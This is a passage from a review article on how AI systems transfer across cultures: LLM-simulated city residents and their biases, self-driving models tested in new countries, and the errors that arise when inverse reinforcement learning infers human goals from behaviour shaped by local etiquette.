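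The result for married people is harder to interpret because the published prompt gives a person's sex, age, race, education and income but not their marital status. If the models never received it, they could hardly have reproduced its effect. However, GPT-4o's answers for leisure differ clearly between married and single people, so the prompts may have contained more than the published version.

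The generated days also had more general faults that are visible without any decision model. They clustered around a few round numbers of hours, varied too little between people, and left too little time for "everything else", which takes up 349 minutes of the average real day. That category presumably includes most housework, shopping and travel, so a traffic simulation built on these days could miss many of the trips it is supposed to predict.

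An earlier study, *Popular LLMs Amplify Race and Gender Disparities in Human Mobility* (Wu and Wang, 2024), found much cruder stereotypes. Wu and Wang gave three models a person's first name, race and sex and asked which of four places the person had most likely visited. When the options were two places associated with wealth and two associated with poverty, GPT-4o chose a wealthy one for 95.2% of White men and 32.9% of Black men. In a separate choice between career-related and everyday places, it chose a career-related one for 12.2% of White men and 2% of White women, a ratio of about six to one. In the 2022 American travel survey, work accounted for 12.8% of White men's trips and 9.4% of White women's, a ratio of 1.4 to one.

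Asking a model for the single most likely place exaggerates gaps between groups. If the model estimated a 55% chance of a shop for women and a 45% chance for men, it would choose the shop for every woman and for no man. A simulation that takes the most likely answer for each resident would exaggerate the gaps in the same way.

These models are old, but newer or larger ones may not solve the problem by themselves. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen and Zhu, 2026) found that simulated survey respondents did far worse than simple statistical baselines on cross-cultural values, and that using a larger model did not fix this.

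### Starting from recorded days

One possible fix is to give the model relevant research before it answers. Qi and colleagues retrieved passages from academic papers on how race and marriage affect people's use of time. They measured how closely each model matched the survey using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For married people, the passages raised GPT-4o's similarity from 0.28 to 0.74 but lowered DeepSeek's from 0.70 to about zero. For Black people, both models' similarity rose slightly but remained strongly negative.

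Xia, Kuang and Hu (2026), in *Empirical Grounding Improves the Realism of LLM Agents Simulating Human Behavior*, simulated 369 residents of Philadelphia in nine groups defined by work, disability and children. They used the 2023 American Time Use Survey to estimate how likely each group was to be doing each activity at each hour, then prompted each agent to follow this routine unless circumstances gave it a reason to change. In a version without the survey data, agents acted on general needs such as hunger, energy and safety, and those representing employed people hardly worked.

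| Comparison | Correlation, ungrounded | Correlation, grounded | Divergence, ungrounded | Divergence, grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day, American Time Use Survey | 0.528 | 0.912 | 0.033 | 0.008 |
| Heatwave, separate household survey | 0.349 | 0.836 | 0.047 | 0.013 |

The normal-day result mostly shows that the agents followed their instructions, since the same survey supplied both the routines and the benchmark. Xia and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the normal-day comparison as a test of reconstruction. The heatwave result is stronger evidence because it uses 603 responses that the researchers collected during a Philadelphia heatwave in July 2024 and kept out of the simulation.

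The match with the survey still does not show how much the language model contributed. People sleep at night and work by day even in a heatwave, so a short program that replayed normal routines and ignored the heat might also have matched the survey well. The researchers do report that the grounded agents' behaviour changed 46% as much as real people's between normal days and the heatwave, and the ungrounded agents' behaviour 21% as much.

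The change measured in real residents may be partly an artefact, because it appears to come from comparing the national time-use survey with the heatwave questionnaire, which recorded activities differently. It includes an increase in work or study during the heatwave, which would be an odd response to heat. Asking the same people to complete the same diary in an ordinary week would separate the effect of the weather from that of the questionnaire.

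### Scoring a diary against similar people

Golrokh Amin and colleagues used real travel diaries only to check their results. Their program generated one fictional person for each of 2,143 small areas of Connecticut from public census and land-use data. Llama 3 then wrote a weekday travel diary for each person without being given the name of the state. The researchers compared each diary with those of at least ten similar people in a Connecticut travel survey, matched where possible on age, employment, income, cars, household size and area.

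The score averages four parts, each between 0 and 1. One measures how close the number of trips is to the group's average. The other three equal one minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence for trip purposes, modes of transport and the time between trips. Llama 3 averaged 0.692, compared with 0.628 for conventional models fitted to the survey. The conventional models did better on the number of trips and the time between them, and Llama 3 did better on trip purposes.

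This scoring method gives higher scores to diaries that resemble the group average, which may not resemble any real person. Suppose that half of a group make every trip by car and the other half make every trip by bus. A real driver's diary would score 0.69 for mode of transport, because it contains no bus trips. An invented diary split equally between car and bus would score a perfect 1. The researchers could learn what score to expect from a realistic diary by comparing each real person's diary with the rest of the group's.

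The score also leaves out how long trips take and what time of day they happen. In the three diaries published as examples, all nine trips last between 45 and 55 minutes, including several of about five miles. The average trip in the survey is also about five miles but takes 16 minutes. The researchers chose these examples because they were coherent, not because they were typical. But if other diaries were similar, a simulation based on them would keep cars on the road about three times as long as in reality, and the realism score would not reflect the error.

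### A test in Japan

The Higashihiroshima simulation is one of the few checked against data from outside the West. Its population closely matches the census, partly because the program forces the match. Li and colleagues compared its daily schedules with the Japanese time-use survey and found an average correlation above 0.86 for the pattern of activities over the day. As in Philadelphia, the survey used for the check had also supplied the timings. The peaks for work and study were still at the wrong times, which the researchers attribute to how the simulation handles lunch breaks.

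Phone records provide a more independent check on commuting. The median simulated commute was 10.1 kilometres, twice the 5.0 kilometres the researchers estimated for 7,525 phone users. A separate formula assigns workplaces according to their capacity and distance from home, so the language model did not cause this error. The phone data do not name the city they come from, so the researchers had to match them to Higashihiroshima by the shape of the coastline and other terrain. They estimate the match is accurate to within 500 metres.

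The weekend simulation was a demonstration with 1,000 residents and no real data for comparison. The program allowed no work or study at weekends, although shops, hospitals and restaurants need staff then. Leisure rose from 3.8% of the day to 37.9%, or about nine hours. The system counts time at home only as sleep or rest, so the simulated residents apparently spent most of those nine hours out of the house. This seems implausible in any country, and the researchers do not present it as a finding about Japanese weekends.

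The language model's part in the simulation may not be specifically Japanese. The published prompts give the model, again Gemma 3 27B, the role of "a resident" with a given age group and occupation, but don't mention Japan. The ratings therefore reflect the kind of resident the model plays by default, while the census, the map and the time-use survey supply the local detail. The prompts also omit sex, so a man and a woman of the same age group and occupation have the same preferences. The fixed list of activities doesn't include worship, so a developer who moved the system to Cairo would have to add it before simulated residents could attend Friday prayers.

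### Whose routine the survey supplies

Grounding an agent in a survey replaces the model's assumptions with the habits of the people surveyed. If a developer gave simulated residents of Cairo the routines from the American Time Use Survey, the agents could match that survey as closely as the simulated Philadelphians did, but they would go to work on Fridays, when most people in Cairo have the day off. *CityBehavEx* takes its limits on daily visits partly from Schneider and colleagues' study of Paris and Chicago, so a developer simulating another city would have to check whether those limits apply there too.

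Most of the evidence on simulated residents is American, including the neighbourhood audit, the time budgets, the heatwave and the travel diaries. Results may be worse elsewhere, particularly if the language model also chooses places or routes. *Understanding the Geospatial Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2025) found that several models were up to 50% worse at reconstructing routes in Africa than in North America. The study tested only knowledge of geography, and a simulation also needs knowledge of routines.

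Suitable surveys are also unevenly available. *Latitudinal trends in human primary activities* (2017) notes that most countries that conduct time-use surveys belong to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The Multinational Time Use Study combines more than 100 national surveys and over a million days of diaries, according to *Fragmented Moments, Balanced Choices* (2024). Researchers could use it to base agents on one country's diaries and test them against another's, which would measure how much less accurate agents are when they follow routines from a different country.

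A city that no survey covers would still need some local diaries, though perhaps not many. The Philadelphia researchers needed only 603 responses to show that their agents reacted too weakly to the heat. A local sample of that size could reveal that agents have the wrong weekend or eat dinner two hours early, if the developers used it only for testing, not to write the agents' routines.

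## Self-driving cars and the unwritten rules of other roads

A simulated resident who eats dinner at the wrong hour makes a forecast less accurate, but a self-driving car acts on its forecasts immediately, so a wrong one can injure someone. Before moving, the car has to predict whether an approaching driver will slow down, whether a pedestrian will cross the road away from a marked crossing, and how small a gap in traffic a driver will accept when pulling out of a side road. It also has to interpret signals. Drivers may flash their headlights to give way or to show that they won't, and they may honk in anger or routinely to let others know they are overtaking.

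In an invented example, the chance that a waiting driver pulls out into a gap of g seconds is

P(pulls out | g) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2 × (g − c)))

Suppose half of all drivers would pull out into a six-second gap at home, while abroad half would pull out into a four-second gap. With a five-second gap, 12% of drivers would pull out at home and 88% abroad. A self-driving car trained at home would predict that a driver abroad will wait, so it would keep its speed. This is concept shift, because drivers in the two places respond differently to the same gap.

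Developers can write a country's traffic law into a self-driving car's software before the car arrives there, but they have to learn driving habits from local traffic. *Cross-cultural Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles Using Data-light Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) defines driving culture as the informal, collective pattern that drivers follow beyond the regulations and sometimes against them. The software often needs to account for both the law and this pattern. For example, the law may require drivers to stop at a crossing, but predicting whether a driver will stop depends on how many drivers usually do.

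### Rules that a car can look up

*GeoDrive-Bench* (Ma, Xiao and Jiang, 2026) tested nine models that process both images and text on their knowledge of local rules. Its 5,053 multiple-choice questions are about street scenes in China, India, Japan, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the wrong options include actions that would be right in another country. On the same type of task, the open-source models' accuracy varied by tens of percentage points between countries. The researchers attribute most of the errors to missing knowledge of local rules rather than misread images, and supplying the relevant rule closed much of the gap.

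The questions never name the country, so a model has to infer it from clues such as number plates. A real car can detect its location and look up the rules, so the test that supplies the rule is more realistic. But accuracy fell sharply when the researchers supplied a rule that didn't apply or put the right one in a long document covering several countries. A developer would do better to load only the rules in force where the car is.

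Each country's scenes also come from a different dataset, so some of the variation may reflect the footage. In one of the main examples, the countries differ in both traffic law and driving side. The researchers contrast China and the United States, which often allow right turns on red, with Japan, Singapore and the United Kingdom, which generally don't. Traffic keeps left in the last three, so a right turn there crosses oncoming traffic, as a left turn does in the United States.

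### From Moscow to Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor

*Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) introduced an early benchmark for predicting how other vehicles move, with 600,000 ten-second scenes recorded by self-driving cars from Yandex, a Russian technology company. A model receives a map and the first five seconds of a scene, then predicts where other vehicles will go in the next five. The researchers trained their models on Moscow scenes without rain or snow and saved scenes from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, Michigan, for the final test.

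Their models propose up to five paths for each vehicle. For five simple networks working together, the average distance between the real path and the closest proposal was 0.78 metres in Moscow and 1.01 metres in the new cities, 30% more. When the researchers weighted the proposals by the model's confidence in each, the error rose by 26%. The distance at the end of the five seconds grew more, from 1.64 to 2.28 metres.

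Driving side can't explain the increase, because traffic keeps right in all three cities. Weather may explain some of it, since the scenes from the new cities include rain and snow. But the error rose by only 16% on a separate set of scenes that also included wet weather, from two Russian towns and Modiin, Israel. That is weak evidence that distance from Moscow mattered too. The researchers did not train a model on data from Tel Aviv or Ann Arbor, so they can't rule out that traffic there is harder to predict.

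Malinin and colleagues also tested whether the models' uncertainty could reveal that a scene came from unfamiliar conditions, and found that it could not. The AUROC for separating the Moscow scenes from the others was between 0.49 and 0.53. Errors grew in unfamiliar conditions, but the uncertainty scores hardly changed. The researchers suggest this may be because other drivers' intentions are uncertain everywhere.

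The uncertainty scores did help to find bad predictions. If a person corrected the predictions one by one, starting with the most uncertain, the remaining error would average 0.26 metres over the whole process, compared with 0.54 metres if the corrections were made in random order. The scores therefore picked out difficult scenes in any city, but they did not show that predictions in general had become less reliable.

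### New streets and new countries

A car can also do worse on an unfamiliar street in a familiar city. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, examined NAVSIM, a standard benchmark recorded in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore, and found that 89.6% of its test scenes lie within four metres of a training scene. They then trained models on a new split of the data that keeps training and test streets separate, and compared them with ordinary models on the same scenes.

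The three models that use cameras or laser sensors lost between 3.4 and 6.1 points on a 100-point driving score. The loss was concentrated at places that the ordinary models' training drives had passed. Some models had learned to draw stretches of road that no camera could see. When the researchers removed Pittsburgh from the training data, two models lost about 11 points there and less than one point in the other cities. Pittsburgh has the same driving side and much the same signs as Boston, so a loss this large can occur even between cities in the same country.

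This makes results from abroad harder to interpret. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports how SparseDrive, a system that plans a car's path from camera images, performed in Singapore after training only in Boston. Poh and colleagues tested the same system on streets that were not in its training data, using data from both cities. The table compares the two studies.

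| Training | Test | Average path error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston and Singapore | mostly familiar streets | 0.61 m | 0.08% |
| Boston and Singapore | unvisited streets | 0.76 m | 0.79% |
| Boston only | Boston | 0.61 m | 0.01% |
| Boston only | Queenstown, Singapore | 1.08 m | 0.10% |
| Boston only | One-North, Singapore | 1.06 m | 0.45% |
| Boston only | Holland Village, Singapore | 1.32 m | 0.51% |

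The Boston model collided at least ten times as often in Singapore as in Boston. But in the other study, unvisited streets alone raised the collision rate about tenfold, to a higher level than in any Singapore district, so the collision figures are poor evidence of a national difference. Path error is better evidence because it rose by 25% on unvisited streets but by 74% to 116% in Singapore. The studies trained the system differently, so subtracting one increase from the other would not give the exact effect of changing country.

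In *COTTA*, Park, Lim and colleagues (2026) took a model trained on American recordings to predict how vehicles move and tested it on data from the South Korean cities of Daejeon and Sejong. Its average error fell from 0.767 to 0.182 after they retrained its final stage on Korean data. They expect that Korean driving habits, such as aggressive lane changes and frequent cut-ins, partly explain the difference. But the American recordings included five seconds of each vehicle's past movement and the Korean ones only two, so the model may have needed retraining just to handle the shorter history. Two cars on fixed routes collected all the Korean data, so the retraining data probably included the test streets. Park and colleagues also don't report the model's error on American data for comparison.

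The American training was still useful. A model trained only on the Korean data had an average error of 0.540, three times that of the retrained model. But the Korean-only model's error at the end of the path was five times its average, which is odd enough to suggest that something went wrong in training.

### Road layout, driving side and conduct

The closest attempt to separate road layout from driving behaviour is *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, by Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026). They trained a driving policy, the part of a system that chooses the car's movements, to imitate human drivers in Boston. In a simulation of Singapore, it reached its goal within nine seconds in 42% of cases. They then had copies of the policy drive together on Singapore's road map, with rewards for reaching the goal and penalties for collisions and leaving the road. A further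 term kept the policy close to the Boston drivers' behaviour. The researchers supplied speed limits and traffic density but no records of how people in Singapore drive. The success rate rose to between 87% and 94%.

Most of the improvement came from vehicles staying on the road. They left the road in 36.0% of cases before this training and 0.9% afterwards, while collisions fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. Practising only on Boston's map helped much less. Adding recorded driving from Singapore to the training brought only a modest further gain.

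These results suggest that road layout, including driving side, causes most of the loss. But the success rate was unlikely to reveal any loss caused by differences in how people drive, because the same policy controls every moving vehicle in the main test. The car therefore never meets a Singaporean driver who gives way less readily than a Bostonian.

The researchers also scored the simulated driving for realism by comparing it with that of real drivers in Singapore. The score rose from 0.68 to about 0.77, while recorded human driving scored 0.81, so about a third of the gap remained. Local habits may account for some of it, but the measure doesn't directly assess horns, signals or courtesy gestures. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues acknowledge that a map captures little of local driving culture.

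The 42% success rate also overstates how much the move to Singapore hurt the Boston policy's performance. A policy trained the same way on drivers in Singapore succeeded in only 55% of cases. The relative regret, the measure used for the taxi model, is therefore 30%, and most of the Boston policy's failures probably occurred because imitation works poorly with so little data.

Which side of the road people drive on seems to matter much more for some training methods than for others. *TerraZero* (2026) trained policies by having them drive among copies of themselves, with no human examples. A policy trained only on maps of American cities scored 0.747 for realism in Singapore, and one whose training included Singapore scored 0.748. By contrast, when Wang, Rahmani and colleagues moved an imitation policy from Singapore to Boston, one of its cars drifted left and hit another vehicle head-on.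 A policy that has learned to follow lanes can change sides more easily than one that has copied drivers who always keep left.

In *ScenePilot-4K*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) give more weight to conduct. They trained a model on video clips from China and tested it in Europe, Japan and South Korea, the United States and elsewhere. It chose the right driving action in only 12% to 13% of cases, and they conclude that such decisions depend more on local conventions than short-range path prediction does. But they don't report its score in China. A model trained on clips from many regions chose correctly only 30% of the time, so the task is hard even without a change of region. The Chinese-trained model also scored higher on overall planning in every foreign region than the many-region model did on its own test.

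Differences in recorded driving can mislead in the same way. Lu and colleagues compared motorway data from three countries and found that speeds were mostly between 15 and 45 metres per second in Germany and below 25 in China and the United States. They present this as a difference in driving culture, but speed limits and congestion could also explain it, since many German motorways have no limit and congestion slows drivers anywhere. To isolate habit, researchers would have to compare drivers who face the same gap at the same speed on similar roads.

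Whatever the cause, the difference may take little data to learn. Lu and colleagues kept a general driving model from Germany and refitted a small set of weights for each new country. With 1.33% of the Chinese data, the refitted model closely reproduced the spread of speeds on Chinese motorways. That doesn't show that it could predict who gives way at a junction, because drivers rarely negotiate priority on motorways.

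### Mixed traffic in India

Layout, vehicle mix and conduct are especially hard to separate where cars, motorcycles, carts, animals and pedestrians share a road with little lane discipline. For *FactorJEPA*, Wanaskar, Jena and colleagues (2026) collected about 1,000 hours of video of such traffic in 22 Indian cities. They used it to test video world models, most of which learn by predicting a compressed description of a hidden part of an image or video.

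Ten existing models scored between 37.5% and 44.4% on a test about movement in the clips, where always giving the most common answer would score 19.5%. Models adapted to the Indian footage scored between 50.3% and 53.2%. Local data helped, but Wanaskar and colleagues did not run the same test on American or European streets, so the low initial scores could mean that the models were unprepared for India or that the questions are hard anywhere.

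FactorJEPA, a model by Wanaskar and colleagues, divides its prediction into three parts: the layout of the scene, the road users and the interactions between them. This could eventually help researchers find out which part fails in a new country. For now, the model infers interactions mainly from how close pairs of road users are and how they move relative to each other. Two vehicles can be close without affecting each other, while a pedestrian's hesitation can stop a car some distance away. Wanaskar and colleagues say the model does not fully represent negotiation among several road users, which depends on yielding and informal signals. They have not tested it outside India.

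Better descriptions of the footage would solve only part of this problem. *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* (Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that describes in words how the vehicles or pedestrians in two sets of images differ. A developer could use it to find unfamiliar vehicles before entering a country. However, the tool compares still images, so it can't show who gives way.

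### What developers report

Developers have far more driving data than academic researchers do, but their published results are harder to check. Wayve, a British company, says its system adapted to American roads with 500 hours of local data collected over eight weeks. The trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International reports the company's claim that the system was "approaching" its British performance in cities and on highways, while UKTN (2025), a technology news site, reports that it did as well as in its British tests.

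Wayve announced its expansion into Germany in March 2025 (Wayve, 2025). According to company figures in Automotive World, its first German results were three times as good as its first American ones. The figures have no unit, so they could refer to anything from interventions by a safety driver to a simulator score. Wayve credits its more varied training data. Another likely reason is that the system had to switch to driving on the right when it moved from Britain to the United States, but not when it moved on to Germany.

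Wayve also says that in each of the three countries, training on data from all three worked better than training on local data alone. But in the phone study of daily activities, pooling data across countries lowered the scores. Both results could be right, because much of driving, such as keeping a safe distance and following a lane, is similar everywhere.

The Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, an investor in Wayve, says the company's system has driven in more than 500 cities in Europe, North America and Japan without being tuned for each one. Not all of those cities were new to the system. According to Wayve's slides about the tour, 61% of them had either no earlier data or only sparse data from partners. The remaining 39% were presumably better represented in the training data.

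Wang, Rahmani and colleagues cite an April 2025 Reuters report that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, began in Tokyo by collecting data with human drivers. They call this approach slow and expensive, and offer their map-based training as an alternative. Waymo also has an interest in that work, because it funds the study's lead author.

### Testing world models for safety

In their 2026 brief on world models, Zhang and colleagues at Stanford conclude that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging these models in safety-critical use. Some benchmarks measure how good a generated video looks, and newer ones test whether it obeys basic physics, but a model can score well on these and still reason poorly about the physical world. Fei-Fei Li, who co-wrote the brief, runs World Labs, a company that builds world models, so the criticism comes partly from inside the industry.

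The brief warns against training a car in a world model and then testing it in the same one. If the model understates the risk of skidding in the rain, the car may learn to drive too fast and still pass the test. Similarly, if simulated pedestrians always wait for a gap, a car may learn not to slow down near them, and no test in that simulation would expose the danger. Zhang and colleagues want existing safety regimes to keep requiring rigorous field tests until better methods are available.

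General driving leaderboards are also a weak guide to safety abroad. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) examined how often driving policies stayed at least 1.5 seconds clear of pedestrians in Singapore. These results had a correlation of at most 0.43 with the policies' leaderboard scores, compared with 0.77 for the same pedestrian measure taken where traffic keeps right. The analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that a developer choosing between policies before entering a country should compare how well they keep clear of pedestrians at home, not their overall scores. That comparison can identify the policy likely to do best abroad, but the developer would still need local tests to find out whether it is safe enough.

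## Inferring what people want from how they behave

A self-driving car predicts what other drivers will do so that it can stay out of their way. An assistant or a household robot may also watch people to learn what they want and help them get it. If it misreads a local custom, the mistake becomes part of the goal it pursues.

The usual method is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a developer writes a reward function, a rule that assigns points to outcomes, and the system learns behaviour that earns many points. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function that explains people's behaviour. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, presents a learned reward function as easier to generalise than copied actions. A robot that only copies how someone sets one table may fail at another, but if it has learned that the aim is a plate for each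 guest, it can find new movements to achieve that.

### The noisy-choice formula

To work back from behaviour to goals, a system needs a model of how people choose. A standard one assumes that people usually pick the better option, but not always:

P(a | s) = exp(β × Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β × Q(s, b))

Here s is the situation, Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect in the long run after taking action a, and the sum runs over all available actions b. The number β sets how reliably the person chooses well. At β = 0 the choice is random, and at a very high β the person almost always takes the best action.

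Developers use the two-option form of this formula, the Bradley-Terry model, to train language models on human feedback. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) explains that people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to score answers so that the formula makes those choices likely. Assumptions about how people choose therefore affect chatbots as well as robots.

### Leaving the last portion

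In an invented example, a guest at a shared meal leaves the last portion for others on 73% of occasions. Eating it would give the guest 2 points of pleasure. Let w be the points the guest gains when someone else has it, and n the points that etiquette adds to leaving it, for instance by sparing the guest disapproving looks. With β = 1,

P(leaves it) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w + n − 2)))

A rate of 73% means w + n − 2 = 1, so w = 3 − n. The system's only data is the rate, so its inference about the guest depends on the etiquette it assumes.

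| Assumed etiquette | n | Inferred w | Leaves the portion at the table | Gives food away where no etiquette applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guests must leave the last portion | 3 | 0 | 73% | 12% |
| No rule | 0 | 3 | 73% | 73% |
| Guests should finish the dish | −1 | 4 | 73% | 88% |

On the first reading, the guest is indifferent to whether others eat, while on the third, the guest is generous enough to break a rule for them. All three readings fit the meals equally well, so watching more meals of the same kind would not show which is right. They predict different behavior only in a new situation, such as when the guest can give food away without anyone knowing.

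*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the features in such models will always miss some things people care about. If a developer leaves out etiquette, the system will attribute etiquette's effect on behavior to the remaining features, in this case the guest's concern for others.

### How far off the assumed human can be

No model of human choice is exact, and Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred goal. When actions vary continuously, the assumed behaviour can be arbitrarily close to real behaviour while the inferred goal is off by at least half the range of possible goals.

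In an example from Hong and colleagues, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and the system has to infer whether the person prefers low or high numbers. The person prefers low numbers but is strongly drawn to one tiny interval near 1, too narrow to change the overall pattern of choices much. If the data contain only a choice from that interval, the system infers the opposite preference. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to affect exactly the actions that were recorded.

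They then prove that the error stays bounded under a condition called strong log-concavity:

expected squared error in the goal ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence between real and assumed behaviour

The constant c is larger when behaviour identifies the goal more sharply. Since the bound applies to the squared error, halving the divergence lowers the guaranteed limit on the error itself by only about 29%. The condition means, roughly, that once an action starts to become rarer as the value of something rises, further rises never make it more common. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, liking chocolate more will not make them switch to vanilla.

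Customs can break this condition. Suppose people leave a dish they dislike, eat one they like and leave a prized one for the oldest person at the table. They then often leave the dishes they value least and most, but rarely those in between. A system that assumed people simply eat the food they prefer would confuse the prized dish with the disliked one.

Hong and colleagues tested the bound in simple simulations and then in Lunar Lander, a game in which players steer a spacecraft to a landing pad. The system had to infer the pad's position from the play of ten people, who often misjudged gravity and crashed before reaching it. The error in the inferred position fell steadily as the researchers made the assumed player less perfect and more like the real ones. This is encouraging, but they improved their model of the player by mixing in the players' actual behaviour. A developer improving a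 model of an unfamiliar culture would not know which changes bring it closer to how people there behave.

### Which mistakes an inference tolerates

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) study which errors in a model of human choice are harmless. If the model assumes people always choose perfectly, no error is harmless. A system that uses the noisy-choice model still infers a goal that identifies the best actions correctly, as long as the real person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often. If the system also has to rank all the worse courses of action correctly, the model can be wrong only about β, which sets how consistently people choose better actions.

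Etiquette easily violates the first condition. A guest may prefer to eat the last portion but usually leave it to be polite, even though leaving it scores worse on food and concern for others. A system that accounts for only those two motives will wrongly infer that the guest prefers to leave it.

The standard models all need the correct discount rate, which measures how much less people value later rewards, and a correct account of what people's actions lead to. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that even a tiny error in either can lead to inferring a very different goal. On a scale from 0 to 1 for the distance between goals, no standard model can guarantee an error below 0.5.

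Suppose a system assumes that people multiply a reward's value by 0.99 for each step of delay, but the true figure is 0.98. A person has no interest in a certain room. A reward function that gives 99 points for entering the room and takes away 100 for leaving one step later fits this person perfectly, because at 0.99 the later loss is worth exactly 99 and cancels the gain. At the true rate of 0.98, the loss is worth only 98, so each visit is worth 1 point. If the reward and penalty are both a thousand times larger, the function fits just as well, but each visit is worth 1,000 points at the true rate.

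Hong and colleagues, by contrast, found that an error in the discount rate has a limited effect. The results are compatible because Hong and colleagues assume that only one goal fits the data best, and the unknown goal in their experiments was a single number, which leaves no room for such strange rewards. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible goals may help, as long as the true goal is still included. That is harder to ensure in a foreign culture, where a developer may not know which motives to include. Skalse and Abate's measure also ignores how much is at stake, so it counts reversing a very weak preference as a large error.

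### Learning altruism from an onion-soup game

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, used inverse reinforcement learning to teach AI agents the values of two cultural groups. They recruited 300 American adults online, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino. Each played a cooking game in which a soup needs three onions and every delivered soup earns points. In the first 60-second round, the participant's onions were close to the stove, while the other player had to walk much further for theirs. The participant could pass an onion across a "cooperation bridge", but this left less time for their own cooking. The other player kept calling for help, and participants did not know it was a program.

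Latino participants passed an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White participants 0.14. The standard deviations were 0.28 and 0.21, so the groups overlapped heavily. The researchers then trained one agent on each group's first-round play. The inferred value of the other player having an onion was 0.27 for the Latino agent and 0.08 for the White agent, on a scale where having onions in one's own pot is worth 1. The ratio between the groups was only 1.7 for onions passed but more than 3 for the inferred values.

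In six new kitchen layouts, the reward function learned from Latino players still favoured sharing more. A harder test used a different task, in which an agent with a regular salary could keep its money or donate some to a poorer agent. The researchers matched the features by hand, so that "other agent has onion" became "other agent has the resource", and carried over the learned values. The agent using the values learned from Latino players donated more often.

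That result follows almost directly from giving one agent a larger reward for the other's welfare. No people played the donation game, so the result does not show that Latino participants would donate more than White ones. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge this and cite Cronk's finding that Maasai men play a trust game differently when the experimenter frames it as a local form of gift-giving. A value learned in one setting may not apply in another, even within the same culture.

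### Two groups in one country

This comparison has an advantage over most of those in earlier cases, because both groups live under the same national laws and played the same game. But other differences remain, including gender. Women made up 78% of the White group and 52% of the Latino group, and men shared more. In a supplement, Oliveira and colleagues say the effect of gender was about 10% and also that it was double the difference between the cultural groups. If men passed 0.1 more onions per soup, the gender mix would explain about a quarter of the raw gap, and if they passed 0.2 more, about half. The group difference remained significant after the researchers controlled for gender, age and politics. But they describe no such adjustment to the data used to train the agents, so the agents may have learned some of the gender difference as culture.

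The measure is also ambiguous. Someone who passes one onion scores 1 if they deliver one soup but 0.25 if they deliver four, so slower cooks can look more generous. Participants may also have understood the game differently. Someone who took the bridge and the calls for help to mean that players should cooperate would share more without caring more about the other player. The researchers did not ask participants about their beliefs or intentions, and the agents' reward function would record either motive as altruism.

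Recent experience also changed what an agent would have learned about a person's values. In the second round, participants had the distant onions, and half of them received a minute of help from the program. Those who were helped roughly doubled their sharing in the third round, when the difference between the cultural groups was no longer statistically significant.

The experiment shows that an agent can learn a difference in average behaviour between two groups of players. It is weak evidence that the difference is cultural, and no evidence of how the method would work between countries. Rajesh Rao, one of the researchers, suggests that a company could fine-tune a model to a culture's values before deploying it there (University of Washington, 2025). The university adds that the method still needs testing with more groups, competing values and real situations.

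### A goal that nobody holds

Records of when people eat can reveal that a forecast puts dinner at the wrong hour, but records of behaviour may not reveal that a system has inferred the wrong goal. In the example of the last portion, a system that assumed no etiquette would infer w = 3 for every guest. Suppose half the guests came from a community where people must leave the last portion, and half from one where they should finish the dish. The true values would then be 0 and 4, so the system would be wrong about every guest's goal even though it predicted their behaviour at the table correctly.

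The harm comes when the system acts. An assistant with w = 3 would give away a user's spare food, because it scores the gift at 3 points and the user's own meal at 2. Users from the first community would lose food they wanted, and the assistant would count each loss as a success.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that even perfect prediction of people's behaviour does not settle what they want. A person who pursues a goal competently behaves exactly like one who has the opposite goal and always picks the worst way to reach it. The behaviour does not rule out the second explanation, even though nobody would accept it. Preferring the simpler explanation does not help, because the two are about equally complex. Developers therefore have to add assumptions about what people value or how they reason, and those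 assumptions may come from the developers' own culture.

### Asking, staying uncertain and learning the norm

One response is to ask people what they want. Researchers are still studying how to choose informative questions. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), for example, considers rewards that the available evidence leaves underspecified. The best question about the last portion would be about a situation where etiquette doesn't apply, because there the first and third readings predict giving rates of 12% and 88% respectively. But answering is also behaviour, and a guest who leaves food to be polite may also say they aren't hungry to be polite.

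A system can also consider several models of the person at once. If it considers the first and third readings equally likely, giving the food away has an expected value of zero, because it gains 2 points under one and loses 2 under the other. If it could learn the truth first, it would give the food away only when the user wanted that, for an expected gain of 1 point. Asking is worthwhile if the burden on the user is less than 1 point. This approach works only if the correct etiquette is among the possibilities the system considers. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that most work on modelling imperfect people assumes that their way of choosing stays fixed, whereas a recent immigrant may be learning new customs.

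A third approach infers the norm together with the goal. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, describe a visitor to a foreign cafeteria who sees someone carry a tray to a distant return point. The person may enjoy returning trays, but a shared rule is more likely. In their fullest model, each person i has their own desire, while one norm affects everybody:

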